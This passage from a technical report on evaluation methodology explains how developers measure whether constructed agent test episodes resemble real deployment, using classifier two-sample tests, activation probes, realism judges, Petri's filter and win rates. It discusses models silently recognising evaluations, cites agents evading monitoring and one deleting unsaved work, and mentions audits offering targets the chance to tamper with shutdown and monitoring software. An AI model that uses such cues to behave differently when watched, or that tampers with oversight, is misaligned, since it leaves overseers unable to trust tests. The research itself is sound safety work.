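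Souly and colleagues ran into that last difficulty. They had instructed their auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made the task worrying in scenarios meant to be harmless. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems rather than give teaching advice, and some targets refused. The researchers then removed the instruction from a version of these scenarios, which kept the tasks harmless but meant that the harmless and hazardous episodes no longer came from quite the same constructor.

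The remaining design is to collect real incidents and near misses. Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough for this. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found agents seriously evading monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Lasting damage is much rarer. Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 1,361 did damage that was easy to reverse and only 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. These counts are rough, since the model that rated severity agreed with human experts on only 64% of a sample. With 11 pairs to judge, an observed win rate near 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

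The way the developer searches for incidents matters as much as the number found. Tang and colleagues could only find cases in which a developer objected in the chat. If an agent had noticed the tiny backup file and stopped, nobody would have complained, even though the agent faced the same hazard. A set of disasters therefore over-represents the states that agents handle badly, which may be the ones where the warning signs are hardest to see. It is better to search for the state itself, such as a backup file far smaller than its table, and to keep every match whatever the agent did next. Near misses, such as a backup that failed with a visible error, add more examples of real logs and users' reactions, but they can't show whether a constructed silent failure looks realistic.

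For a hazard like this one, the developer can produce some of the missing evidence by filling the disk of a test server and running the real backup script. This would create a real success message and a real truncated file to compare with the constructed ones. It would not show how often backups fail this way, or what else is usually happening at a company when they do.

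## Classifiers trained to separate constructed from real episodes

A developer with a reference set of real episodes can train a classifier to tell them from constructed ones. If the classifier does better than chance on episodes it has not seen, the two sets differ, and its accuracy puts a lower limit on how much. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. The idea dates to at least 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab worked out its main statistical properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016).

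### The test step by step

Suppose the developer has 1,000 constructed migrations and 1,000 real ones, all cut off just before the backup starts so that the classifier can't use the hazard to identify the constructed ones. The test has five steps.

1. Label each constructed episode 0 and each real one 1.
2. Shuffle the episodes, set 400 aside and keep 1,600 for training. (*DIAL* (2025), which trains simulated users, has the same numbers.)
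3. Train a classifier on the 1,600 to estimate the probability that an episode is real.
4. Run it on the 400 held-out episodes, count an estimate above one half as "real", and work out the share of correct answers.
5. Compare that share with what guessing would give.

If P and Q are identical, an episode contains no information about its label, so each held-out answer is right with probability 1/2, whatever the classifier has learned. Each answer has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the accuracy over n independent answers has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For large n, its distribution is roughly normal.

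With 400 held-out episodes, the standard error is the square root of 1/1,600, or 2.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is 6 points above chance, or 2.4 standard errors. Guessing would do this well less than 1% of the time.

### From accuracy to total variation distance

Let A be the set of episodes that a classifier labels as constructed. It is right about a share P(A) of the constructed episodes and a share 1 − Q(A) of the real ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares:

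balanced accuracy = 1/2 × [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = 1/2 + 1/2 × [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best possible classifier makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, which means that A contains exactly the episodes where P(s) is greater than Q(s). The difference is then the total by which P exceeds Q on those episodes. Both distributions add up to 1, so P must fall short of Q by the same total on all the others. Each total is therefore half the summed absolute difference between P and Q, which is the total variation distance:

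best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV(P, Q)/2

If constructed and real episodes are equally common, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between them. The distance is therefore at least 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 56% gives an estimated lower bound of 0.12. Allowing for sampling noise, the 95% lower limit on the accuracy is about 52%, which reduces the bound to about 0.04.

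The same distance can come from a slight difference in every episode or an obvious difference in a few. Suppose 5% of the constructed migrations contain a log entry dated after the session ended, and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones. The distance is 0.05 and the best possible accuracy is 52.5%, so a test on 400 episodes would usually miss the difference. Yet a target model that detected the date could identify those 5% as constructed with certainty. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest also looking at individual predictions, because the episodes that the classifier labels correctly and confidently show where P and Q differ.

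Many studies report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random real episode as more real than a random constructed one, so guessing gives 0.5. It depends only on how the classifier ranks episodes, so it needs no cut-off between "real" and "constructed". The AUC converts to total variation differently from accuracy. An AUC of *a* implies a distance of at least 1 − √(2 − 2*a*), which is only 0.06 for an AUC of 0.56.

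### Why chance accuracy does not prove a match

A small test can easily miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. If the true accuracy is 56%, the test has 78% power with 400 held-out episodes and 33% with 100. Holding out more episodes increases n but leaves fewer for training, which tends to reduce ε.

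The classifier may also be too weak. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) treats this as a main flaw of the standard test and proposes a version that loses less power when the classifier is poor. The loss of power can be large. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,146 conversations between people and a shopping assistant with 3,549 in which a model played the shopper. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite told the two apart with 57% accuracy when prompted and 99% after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Souly and colleagues used prompted models when they got near-chance results on reruns of their coworkers' sessions, so a trained classifier might well have separated those sessions too.

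To claim that two sets match, a developer has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows how hard this is with few items. A prompted judge saw 30 real and 30 synthetic course reviews and got 43% right, which does not differ significantly from chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a match only if the accuracy was within 10 points of 50%. They could not accept one because the 95% interval ran from 32% to 56%, extending below the 40% limit. The judge called almost every review real, including all the synthetic ones, so all 26 of its correct answers were on real reviews.

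A published test on synthetic traces has a similar problem. Khanal and Narayan (2026), in *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection*, generated artificial logs of supercomputers, cloud platforms and data-processing systems. The logs record software activity that involves no language-model agent. Their method infers which steps can follow which, then generates only sequences that obey those rules. A classifier that compared whole traces had an average AUC of 0.503, against 0.524 for the best competing method.

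The classifier may not have been very sensitive, so the match may not be as near-perfect as it looks. When Khanal and Narayan removed the inferred rules from their method, 29% of the steps in the synthetic traces broke those rules, yet the AUC rose only to 0.621. A classifier that checked the order of steps should have easily detected such traces, provided that real traces rarely break the rules. Short sequences of steps also occurred at measurably different frequencies in the real logs and the best synthetic ones.

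### Shortcuts in agent episodes

A trained classifier uses anything that predicts the label, including accidents of how the developer collected the two sets. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would treat a prompt as a test. In an extreme case, every prompt in one benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.973.

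Length is the most obvious shortcut for a classifier. If a simulated audit stops after 30 turns and real sessions run for hundreds, the classifier can separate them by length alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for real users' first messages. She sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user messages from each bin. A developer can do the same with the number of tool calls or tokens. The result then applies only to real sessions of the matched lengths. Matching also hides the problem if constructed episodes are generally too short, so the developer should report the lengths separately.

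**Truncation** determines which part of a long episode the classifier receives. Many text classifiers accept a limited number of tokens, and in a forty-call migration the first few thousand may cover only the system prompt and the opening request. The classifier's accuracy, high or low, then provides no information about the failed backup. Scaffolds such as Codex also condense long histories, so late in a real session the context may contain a summary where the constructed one has forty full results.

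**Timestamps and file paths** are easy to overlook. If the real sessions date from spring and the developer built the others on a single day in November, a classifier can separate them by date alone. Removing dates may not be enough, because the intervals between actions also carry information. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses the order and timing of actions to identify which model is driving a web browser. Paths can reveal a test machine or a particular user's home folder. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies the model behind a coding agent from its behaviour, removes raw file paths, delays, credentials and the names of models and providers before training.

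**Model style** is much harder to remove. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a reply, and it was right 97.1% of the time. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%, falling to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph and 91.4% when they had to use plain text. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the replies. Agents' actions also reveal their style. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, identified coding agents from the kinds of action they took with 85.7% accuracy, against 11.1% for guessing. For one agent, built on Claude 4, 60% of all transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another.

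If one model produced the real sessions and another wrote the constructed histories, a classifier may only be distinguishing the two models. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they compared simulated users with real ones in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. Their classifier separated the conversations perfectly when it saw the assistants' replies, because different assistants had written the replies in each set, so they showed it only the users' messages. For agent episodes, the developer could restrict the classifier to user messages and tool results, or use real sessions from the same model that wrote the constructed histories.

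Developers should remove a shortcut only if the target model would not see it. A file date that exists only in the developer's database is irrelevant to realism. But if the target will read a history written in another model's style, that difference is part of the constructed state, and the developer should measure it separately instead of deleting it.

### Grouped splits, simple baselines and real-versus-real controls

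Related episodes can inflate a classifier's test accuracy if some are in the training data and others are in the test data. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyses a release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions from 205 code repositories, or about 29 per repository. If these sessions are split at random, a classifier can learn that a certain project name means "real" and use it to label test sessions from the same project. A grouped split prevents this by putting all the sessions from one repository on the same side. Constructed episodes that share a seed instruction should also stay together, as should a real episode and any constructed episode the developer made by editing it.

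Even with grouping, the standard error needs correcting, because the variance of 1/(4n) assumes n independent answers and sessions from one repository are not independent. Suppose the 400 held-out episodes come in groups of 20, and the classifier's correctness has a correlation of 0.2 between episodes in the same group. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, the same as for about 83 independent episodes. The standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.055, so an accuracy of 56% is only 1.1 standard errors above chance.

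A safer way to find the chance range is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the test each time and count how often the result is at least as good as with the true labels. *ASK-NN* (2026), a related test based on nearest neighbours, needed this step because its theoretical formula gave unreliable false-alarm rates on text. Shuffling brought those rates close to the intended level without much loss of power. The developer has to take the groups into account here as well, for example by swapping labels only within each pair of an original and its edited copy.

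Simple baselines show how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from trivial cues. A useful baseline for agent episodes sees only the names of the tools in order, with no arguments, results or messages. If it reaches 90% accuracy and a fine-tuned language model reaches 92%, most of the measured difference between constructed and real episodes could lie in which tools the agent called and in what order. Meshi and colleagues separated real shoppers from simulated ones 92% of the time with a baseline that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, without analyzing how the conversation developed.

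A real-versus-real control tests the procedure. The developer randomly splits the real sessions into two groups, keeping all sessions from the same repository together, then labels one group "constructed" and reruns the procedure. The accuracy should be close to 50%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran this kind of control with conference papers. Their neural-network test wrongly found a difference in 0.2% of runs when both samples came from papers on Bayesian methods, and it detected the difference between Bayesian and deep-learning papers in every run.

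It also helps to compare real groups that differ in an ordinary way, such as sessions from April and September. If a classifier separates those with 70% accuracy, then 70% accuracy on constructed versus real sessions is within the normal variation of deployment. Meshi and colleagues compared behavioural statistics between separate groups of human shoppers and found no significant differences, so variation among people did not explain the gap between people and simulators.

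The developer also needs a new classifier for each construction method. Meshi and colleagues trained one on conversations from a simulator that worked from a prompt alone. It detected only 4% of the conversations from a fine-tuned simulator, although a classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations detected all of them.

Using a classifier's score as a training target soon makes it unreliable as a measurement. When Gul and colleagues rewarded a simulated user for fooling a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Retraining the classifier every 25 steps worked far better, but a new classifier trained on the final simulator's output still gave the simulated conversations an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for human ones.

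### Choosing what the classifier reads

Features computed from an episode can lose information about it but can't add any. The total variation distance between the features of constructed and real episodes is therefore at most the distance between the full episodes, and a richer input can never lower the best possible accuracy. In practice, a richer input also requires more training data and gives the classifier more shortcuts.

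Summary features, such as the number of tool calls or the share that fail, work with a small reference set and are easy to interpret. But constructed episodes can easily match them without being realistic. *AutoSim* (2026), a simulator of people using conversational search, therefore reports both message statistics and the AUC of a trained classifier. A developer can write an average message length into a prompt, but matching a few such numbers is not enough to make the classifier label simulated conversations as human. In the shopping data, the two simulators that drew on human examples produced statistics that looked close to people's, yet the trained classifier still identified nearly all their conversations as simulated.

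A text embedding turns an episode into a fixed-length list of numbers that reflects its wording and subject. Training a simple classifier on ready-made embeddings takes little compute, but a single vector for a forty-call history may lose a detail such as the one row count that contradicts the log. Fine-tuning the whole language model lets it learn which details matter. The choice of model makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned five embedding models to identify which of four untuned language models had written a text. Accuracy ranged from 66.0% with BERT, an early model, to 87.3% with the newest one, so a developer who had tried only BERT would have underestimated how distinguishable the texts were. Accuracy also kept improving up to about 10,000 training texts per model, and most developers have far fewer real episodes than that for a specific hazard.

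### Probes on the target model's activations

A developer can also train the classifier on the target model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces to represent the text processed so far. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. The developer runs real and constructed prefixes through the target, records the activations at the end of each, and trains a probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode the difference in a simple form. This does not show that the target uses the difference or connects it with being tested.

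Most published probes look for evaluation awareness directly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracted a model's average activations in deployment contexts from those in testing contexts and used the difference as a probe. It compared these probes with random ones and with simple rules based on prompt length and special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) then applied the method to models of many sizes.

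Devbunova showed that such probes can easily learn a prompt's format instead. She trained one on the model Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. When another model rewrote the users' messages in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. It also missed every evaluation item phrased as ordinary conversation. She trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and context. This probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and identified all the conversational evaluation items. However, those items came from a single dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

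In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probes with what models mention in their output. They built the probes from 16 pairs of prompts that explicitly state whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator. In all six open models tested, the probe separated WildChat messages from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Choosing the best of many layers inflates that figure. The two sources also differ in format, so Devbunova's objection may apply here.

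A judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's across prompts stayed below 0.19, and for most models it was no stronger than a random direction would give. A strong correlation is hard to find when models mention a test so rarely, but the probe clearly did not predict which prompts would lead them to do so.

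Changing the activations gives mixed results. When Heidari and colleagues pushed them towards the evaluation side of the probe, the models more often mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the signal in 35 models, typically strongest a little before the middle layer. But changing a single layer had almost no effect on behaviour in the three models the paper reports, so a model can represent the difference without acting on it.

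None of these studies could check whether a model had silently recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this recognition visible by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using detectors built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant.

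The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. A probe built from paired prompts like those Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. On one of the four sets, none of these three methods clearly beat chance.

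The sign used for the label mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, and it hardly ever appeared in agent tasks. In one set of simulated workplace scenarios, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt identified the scenario as an evaluation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well probes would work on something like the migration.

There is other evidence that models recognise tests without mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Between the same two models, the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer therefore can't infer from a target's silence that it believed a constructed state was real, and current probes are not reliable enough to determine this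 for a single episode.

### Reweighting constructed states with density ratios

A classifier's scores can also help to correct a constructed set. Let r(s) be the probability that the classifier gives to episode s being real. If it trained on n_P constructed and n_Q real episodes and its probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives:

r(s) = n_Q Q(s) / [n_Q Q(s) + n_P P(s)]

Dividing r(s) by 1 − r(s) and rearranging gives the density ratio w(s), which is how much more common the episode is in deployment than in the constructed set:

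w(s) = Q(s) / P(s) = (n_P / n_Q) × r(s) / [1 − r(s)]

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test on this relation. With equal numbers of real and constructed episodes, the density ratio equals the odds that the episode is real, so an r(s) of 0.8 gives a weight of 4 and an r(s) of 0.2 gives 0.25.

Weighting each constructed state by w(s) makes averages over P equal to averages over Q. Suppose a developer has built 500 failed-backup states, 450 caused by full disks and 50 by expired passwords, but a company's incident records show the two causes are equally common. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for full disks and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for expired passwords. If the agent drops the table in 2% of the full-disk states and 10% of the expired-password states, the plain average is 2.8% and the weighted average is 6%. In training, the developer can multiply each state's contribution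 by its weight or draw states in proportion to their weights.

The cost is a smaller effective sample, because the result now depends heavily on the 50 expired-password states. A common approximation is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 500² / 1,389, or 180 states instead of 500. A few very large weights would reduce it much further. If five states had a weight of 50 each and the other 495 shared the remaining half of the total weight, the effective sample size would be about 20. The forecast would then depend heavily on what the agent did in those five states.

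Overconfident classifiers produce such weights. With equal numbers of real and constructed episodes, a score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a score of 0.999 gives 999, although few classifiers are accurate enough for that difference to be meaningful. The developer can adjust the scores on held-out data and cap the weights, which stabilises the average but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected. Shortcuts also distort the weights. A classifier that relies on file paths will give large weights to migrations with realistic paths, regardless of why the backup failed. It is safer to train the classifier only on the features whose frequencies need correcting, such as the cause of the failure and the table size.

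Reweighting works only where constructed and real states overlap. If a classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, as it did with the simulated shoppers, nearly all the constructed states get weights close to zero and the few exceptions carry most of the total weight. Reweighting also can't add cases that the constructed set lacks. If every backup in that set failed because of a full disk, no choice of weights can add a backup that failed because of an expired password.

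## Human and model judges of realism

A trained classifier needs hundreds of labelled episodes, but a developer may have only twenty or thirty real ones. People and prompted language models can judge an episode without that training. They can also explain their verdicts, so the developer can see what to fix. The simplest method is to show the judge one episode and ask how real it looks.

### People rating simulated users and tools

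In ToolEmu (2023), an early example, a language model made up the results of an agent's tool calls, and human reviewers judged whether the accidents that followed could have happened with real tools. The reviewers accepted just over two thirds of the accidents. They checked only for plausibility, so a made-up log could pass even if it looked nothing like the output of a real backup script.

More recent checks often concern simulated users. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three specialists labelled 100 episodes. Among other things, they judged whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. They had the same information as the model judge but did not see its verdicts. The standard was lenient, since a user who sounded slightly unnatural, or who left early after an apparent mistake by the agent, still passed.

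*VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, collected finer ratings. For each use case, two graduate students rated the user's messages in 150 conversations. They agreed most on how human the messages sounded, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66, and least on whether the user stuck to one goal, with a tau of 0.47. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If ties are ignored, the students ordered 83% of pairs the same way when rating how human the messages sounded and 74% when rating whether the user stuck to one goal. Both students had built interactive agents, so people without that experience might agree less.

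In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) generated customer-service conversations to test a method of choosing tools for an agent. They paired these with conversations from the benchmark τ²-bench and asked three colleagues from outside the project to pick the human-written conversation in each pair, telling them there was exactly one. The three judges picked the generated conversation in 40 (68%) of the 59 pairs where they reached a decision. A model judge did so in 57% of retail pairs and 69% of telecoms pairs.

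If the reviewers had been guessing, 40 out of 59 would be 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number, so they were probably reacting to a real difference and misreading it. But language models play both the assistant and the customer in τ²-bench, so the reviewers were comparing two kinds of generated dialogue, and the study doesn't show that people mistake generated users for real ones. The reviewers also judged only the wording, because Kher and colleagues had masked the tool calls and hidden their results. In the migration example, that would remove the backup log, the file sizes and the row counts.

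### Agreement between people and models

In *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of realism. Three people rated 198 prompts and transcripts on a scale from obviously a test to obviously real use. Correlations between raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 for chats and from 0.48 to 0.67 for agent episodes. The researchers treated the average human rating as the truth, and ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with that average at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent episodes.

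These correlations measure agreement about what looks real, and the people and the models could share the same mistakes. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.9, higher than the ratings of any two people. This is partly because each model's score averaged many questions, which makes it steadier than one person's rating. Still, a second model judge may add less independent evidence than a developer would expect.

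A later paper from the same group, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), scored verdicts against each transcript's actual origin, covering nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the best model AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent episodes. People scored higher overall, at 0.92 in a simple comparison. *EvalDetectBench* tested 12 models on a newer collection of 746 transcripts and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always scored highest. The two collections differ and the newer study did not test people, so it is unclear whether today's models outperform people.

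Even if people are as accurate as the target overall, the target may notice different things. An engineer reviewing a constructed migration will probably skim most of the forty tool results, while the target processes every token and may connect a row count in the twelfth result with a log line in the thirty-first. Models may also pick up regularities that readers can't put into words. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified chat models by their writing, so the text does contain such regularities. And if the developer trains the target on thousands of states from one simulator, the target sees far more of that simulator's patterns than any reviewer does. Reviewers can therefore identify states that need fixing, but the target may still detect that a state they accepted was constructed.

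### Asking a model about one episode

Kissane and colleagues tested single ratings as an alternative to comparing pairs. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a whole transcript and asked it for a rating from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings clustered around a few values, mostly near the two ends, so they are a poor guide for improving constructed states. If a migration transcript gets a 1 because of its tidy logs and oddly formal user, it may still get a 1 after the developer fixes the logs.

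Some confident ratings were also wrong, as when Sonnet 4.5 rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. In a comment on Pimpale and colleagues' report, Fabien Roger, one of Kissane's co-authors, described a better result from an earlier experiment with a similar question. Sonnet 4 judged 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic three times each and called 94 of them real every time. The other six looked as though they might have been internal tests. A differently worded question, in which an auditor asks for help finding tests among user data, produced many more false alarms.

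The wording of the question can change a judge's answer. *EvalDetectBench* had GPT-5.4 judge transcripts from two benchmarks, one built from real software bugs and the other from professional office tasks. When asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, GPT-5.4 almost never answered measurement. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it answered benchmark more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable because a test can also resemble real work.

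Models also weigh the same evidence differently. One office task asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentioned that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 treated it as also consistent with a real client reviewing the work. Because no set of questions suited every judge, *EvalDetectBench* uses a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each judge from a list of 20. This raised the AUC by up to 0.08 compared with Needham and colleagues' fixed set of five.

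Verdicts also depend on which model produced the transcript. In another experiment, *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge real sessions produced by each of the six. Every judge found Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. Which model produced a session explained 11% of the variation in verdicts, although none of the sessions was a test. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own hardly reduced this effect. A developer who replays one company's sessions with another company's model could therefore see the realism rating change for reasons unrelated to the hazard or the tool results.

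The question itself can also make a judge suspicious. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that models sometimes took being asked about a test as evidence that they were seeing one. If the question raises suspicion equally for every transcript, the AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the judge ranks the transcripts. But a question that raises more suspicion about ambiguous real sessions than about obvious tests would distort the AUC.

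Alarming content also biases realism judgments. Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake harmful real chats for tests, and it was somewhat suspicious of real users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this pattern. If a real company's backup failed just before its agent dropped the production table, a judge like Sonnet 4.5 might mistake the episode for a test. A developer who used such a judge's realism ratings to select training states would tend to discard the most dangerous ones.

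### Petri's realism filter

A developer can also have a model judge each piece of a state before the target sees it. Anthropic added such a filter to Petri in January 2026. Before the auditor sends a user message or an invented tool result, a second model scores it against written instructions on realism. If the score is too low, the auditor has to rewrite it. In the migration, the filter might reject a log entry dated after the session ended.

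The filter should remove environment cues and leave the task cues that carry the hazard. Anthropic admits that the boundary is unclear and that the filter sometimes rejects too much or too little.

On Claude models, the filter reduced by a median of 37% the signs that targets recognised the test. Rewriting the seed instructions reduced them by 22%, and doing both by 47%. Most targets misbehaved at about the same rate as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a likely reason. Some targets missed the opportunity to misbehave because the more realistic audits presented it later and surrounded it with routine material.

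Anthropic developed these changes by reducing what models said about being tested, and says it has no firm evidence of how much they reduce models' unspoken recognition of tests. The filter looks less effective in comparisons with real episodes. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding audits of GPT-5.5, it did not raise the realism win rate above 1%.

### The realism win rate

The realism win rate avoids some of the problems of single ratings by making the judge choose. A judge who suspects everything must still pick one episode in each pair as real, so general suspicion cancels out. Kissane and colleagues pair each constructed episode with every episode in the reference set. With C constructed and R real episodes:

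realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge picks the constructed episode) / (C × R)

For a consistent judge, this number contains the same information as the AUC. Suppose the judge has a fixed realism score f for every episode and always picks the higher one. In a random pair of a constructed episode c and a real episode r, the constructed one wins if f(c) > f(r), while the AUC is the probability that f(r) > f(c). If ties count as half in both, the two probabilities add up to 1:

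realism win rate = 1 − AUC

For example, if three constructed migrations score 2, 3 and 6 and three real ones score 4, 7 and 9, the constructed migration scores higher in only one of the nine pairs (6 against 4). The win rate is therefore 1/9, or 11%, and the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

The win rate, W, also puts a lower limit on the total variation distance between constructed and real episodes. Substituting 1 − W for the AUC in the earlier formula gives a distance of at least 1 − √(2W). A win rate of 10% implies a distance of at least 0.55, and the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reached with real deployment materials implies at least 0.19. These figures ignore sampling error. The limit holds even if the judge is inconsistent, as long as the order within each pair is random.

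Judging pairs is also easier than the target's task, because the target sees only one state. Suppose half of the constructed episodes contain an obvious flaw, half of the real ones contain something no simulator would produce, and the rest are indistinguishable. A perfect judge of single episodes would recognise half of them and guess the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. A perfect judge of pairs would have to guess only when neither episode contained one of these clues, which happens in a quarter of cases, so its accuracy would be 87.5%. The target might therefore fail to recognise many constructed states that a judge can identify in a pair.

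Kissane and colleagues compared the win rate with single ratings and a count of the target's remarks about being tested. Real system prompts, tools and codebases improved realism by all three measures. The win rate varied more smoothly from one audit to another, so it was the most useful for deciding whether a small change had helped.

They also tried showing the judge many real transcripts and one constructed one, and asking it to find the constructed one. This seems stricter, because a judge guessing among 20 transcripts would be right only 5% of the time. But the real transcripts came from a narrow source, so the judge could look for whatever they shared. When most of them were short WildChat conversations, the judge mentioned that the audit was much longer than the rest, probably because of that contrast and not because it assumed tests are always long. A judge shown only one real and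 one constructed transcript can't tell what is typical of the reference set. Twenty agent episodes also often contained more text than the judge could read at once.

### Where judges are inconsistent

In practice, judges' choices don't fit a single fixed score for each episode. Ahlqvist and colleagues found this when they rebuilt 50 real coding tasks in two ways, with ordinary Petri and with the target inside a real scaffold. Averaged over five versions of the experiment, the ordinary rebuilds won 15.8% of comparisons with the original sessions and the scaffold rebuilds won 13.6%. But when the judge compared the two rebuilds directly, it preferred the scaffold version 59.2% of the time.

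The same contradiction appeared within single tasks in 13 of 250 cases. The ordinary rebuild did better against the original than the scaffold rebuild did, but lost to the scaffold rebuild when the two were compared directly. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that transcripts can be realistic in different respects, so that each comparison depends on a different feature. Chance may also have contributed, because each comparison rested on only two verdicts. Either way, a developer choosing between two construction methods should compare both with real episodes, because comparing them only with each other can favour the method that is further from deployment.

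Win rates also depend on which episodes are paired. With Opus 4.8 as judge, rebuilds improved by one of the researchers' methods won 27% of comparisons with all 50 real sessions. Rates in their same-task comparisons were lower, below 20%, probably because small differences in the tool results are easier to see when both episodes share a task.

Picking the best of several attempts inflates the win rate. Petri's auditor can roll back, so one audit may contain several versions of a conversation. For audits of Sonnet 4.6, Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the version with the highest win rate. The kept versions averaged 25.8% when the same comparisons were used to choose and score them, but 17.6% when half the comparisons were used to choose and the other half to score. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 4.6% and 1.6%. Ordinary audits had a win rate of 2.0%, so the apparent improvement was almost entirely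 luck. Any developer who generates many states and keeps the best-scoring ones needs fresh real episodes for the final measurement.

A large number of comparisons can also make the result look more precise than it is. Kissane and colleagues' main experiment compared 50 audits with 25 real sessions, giving 1,250 pairs. One unusually messy real session appears in 50 of those pairs and can lower the win rate across all of them. The developer should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes, both constructed and real, instead of treating every pair as independent.

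### Order effects in the SPAR study

Menon studied the win rate as part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), using ten constructed transcripts from Petri and ten real technical conversations from WildChat. In five of the constructed transcripts, the target could tamper with a script that would shut it down. In the other five, it could tamper with software that was monitoring it. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 judged every pair of constructed and real transcripts three times in each order, which gave 300 comparisons per scenario.

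Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the constructed transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. The judges' reasoning also changed with the order. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but that it reflected "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

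Menon therefore recommends balancing the order, which means showing every pair both ways round. Suppose a developer compares ten constructed migrations with ten real ones, for 100 pairs, and gets these results:

| Result of the two comparisons | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Constructed episode wins in both orders | 15 |
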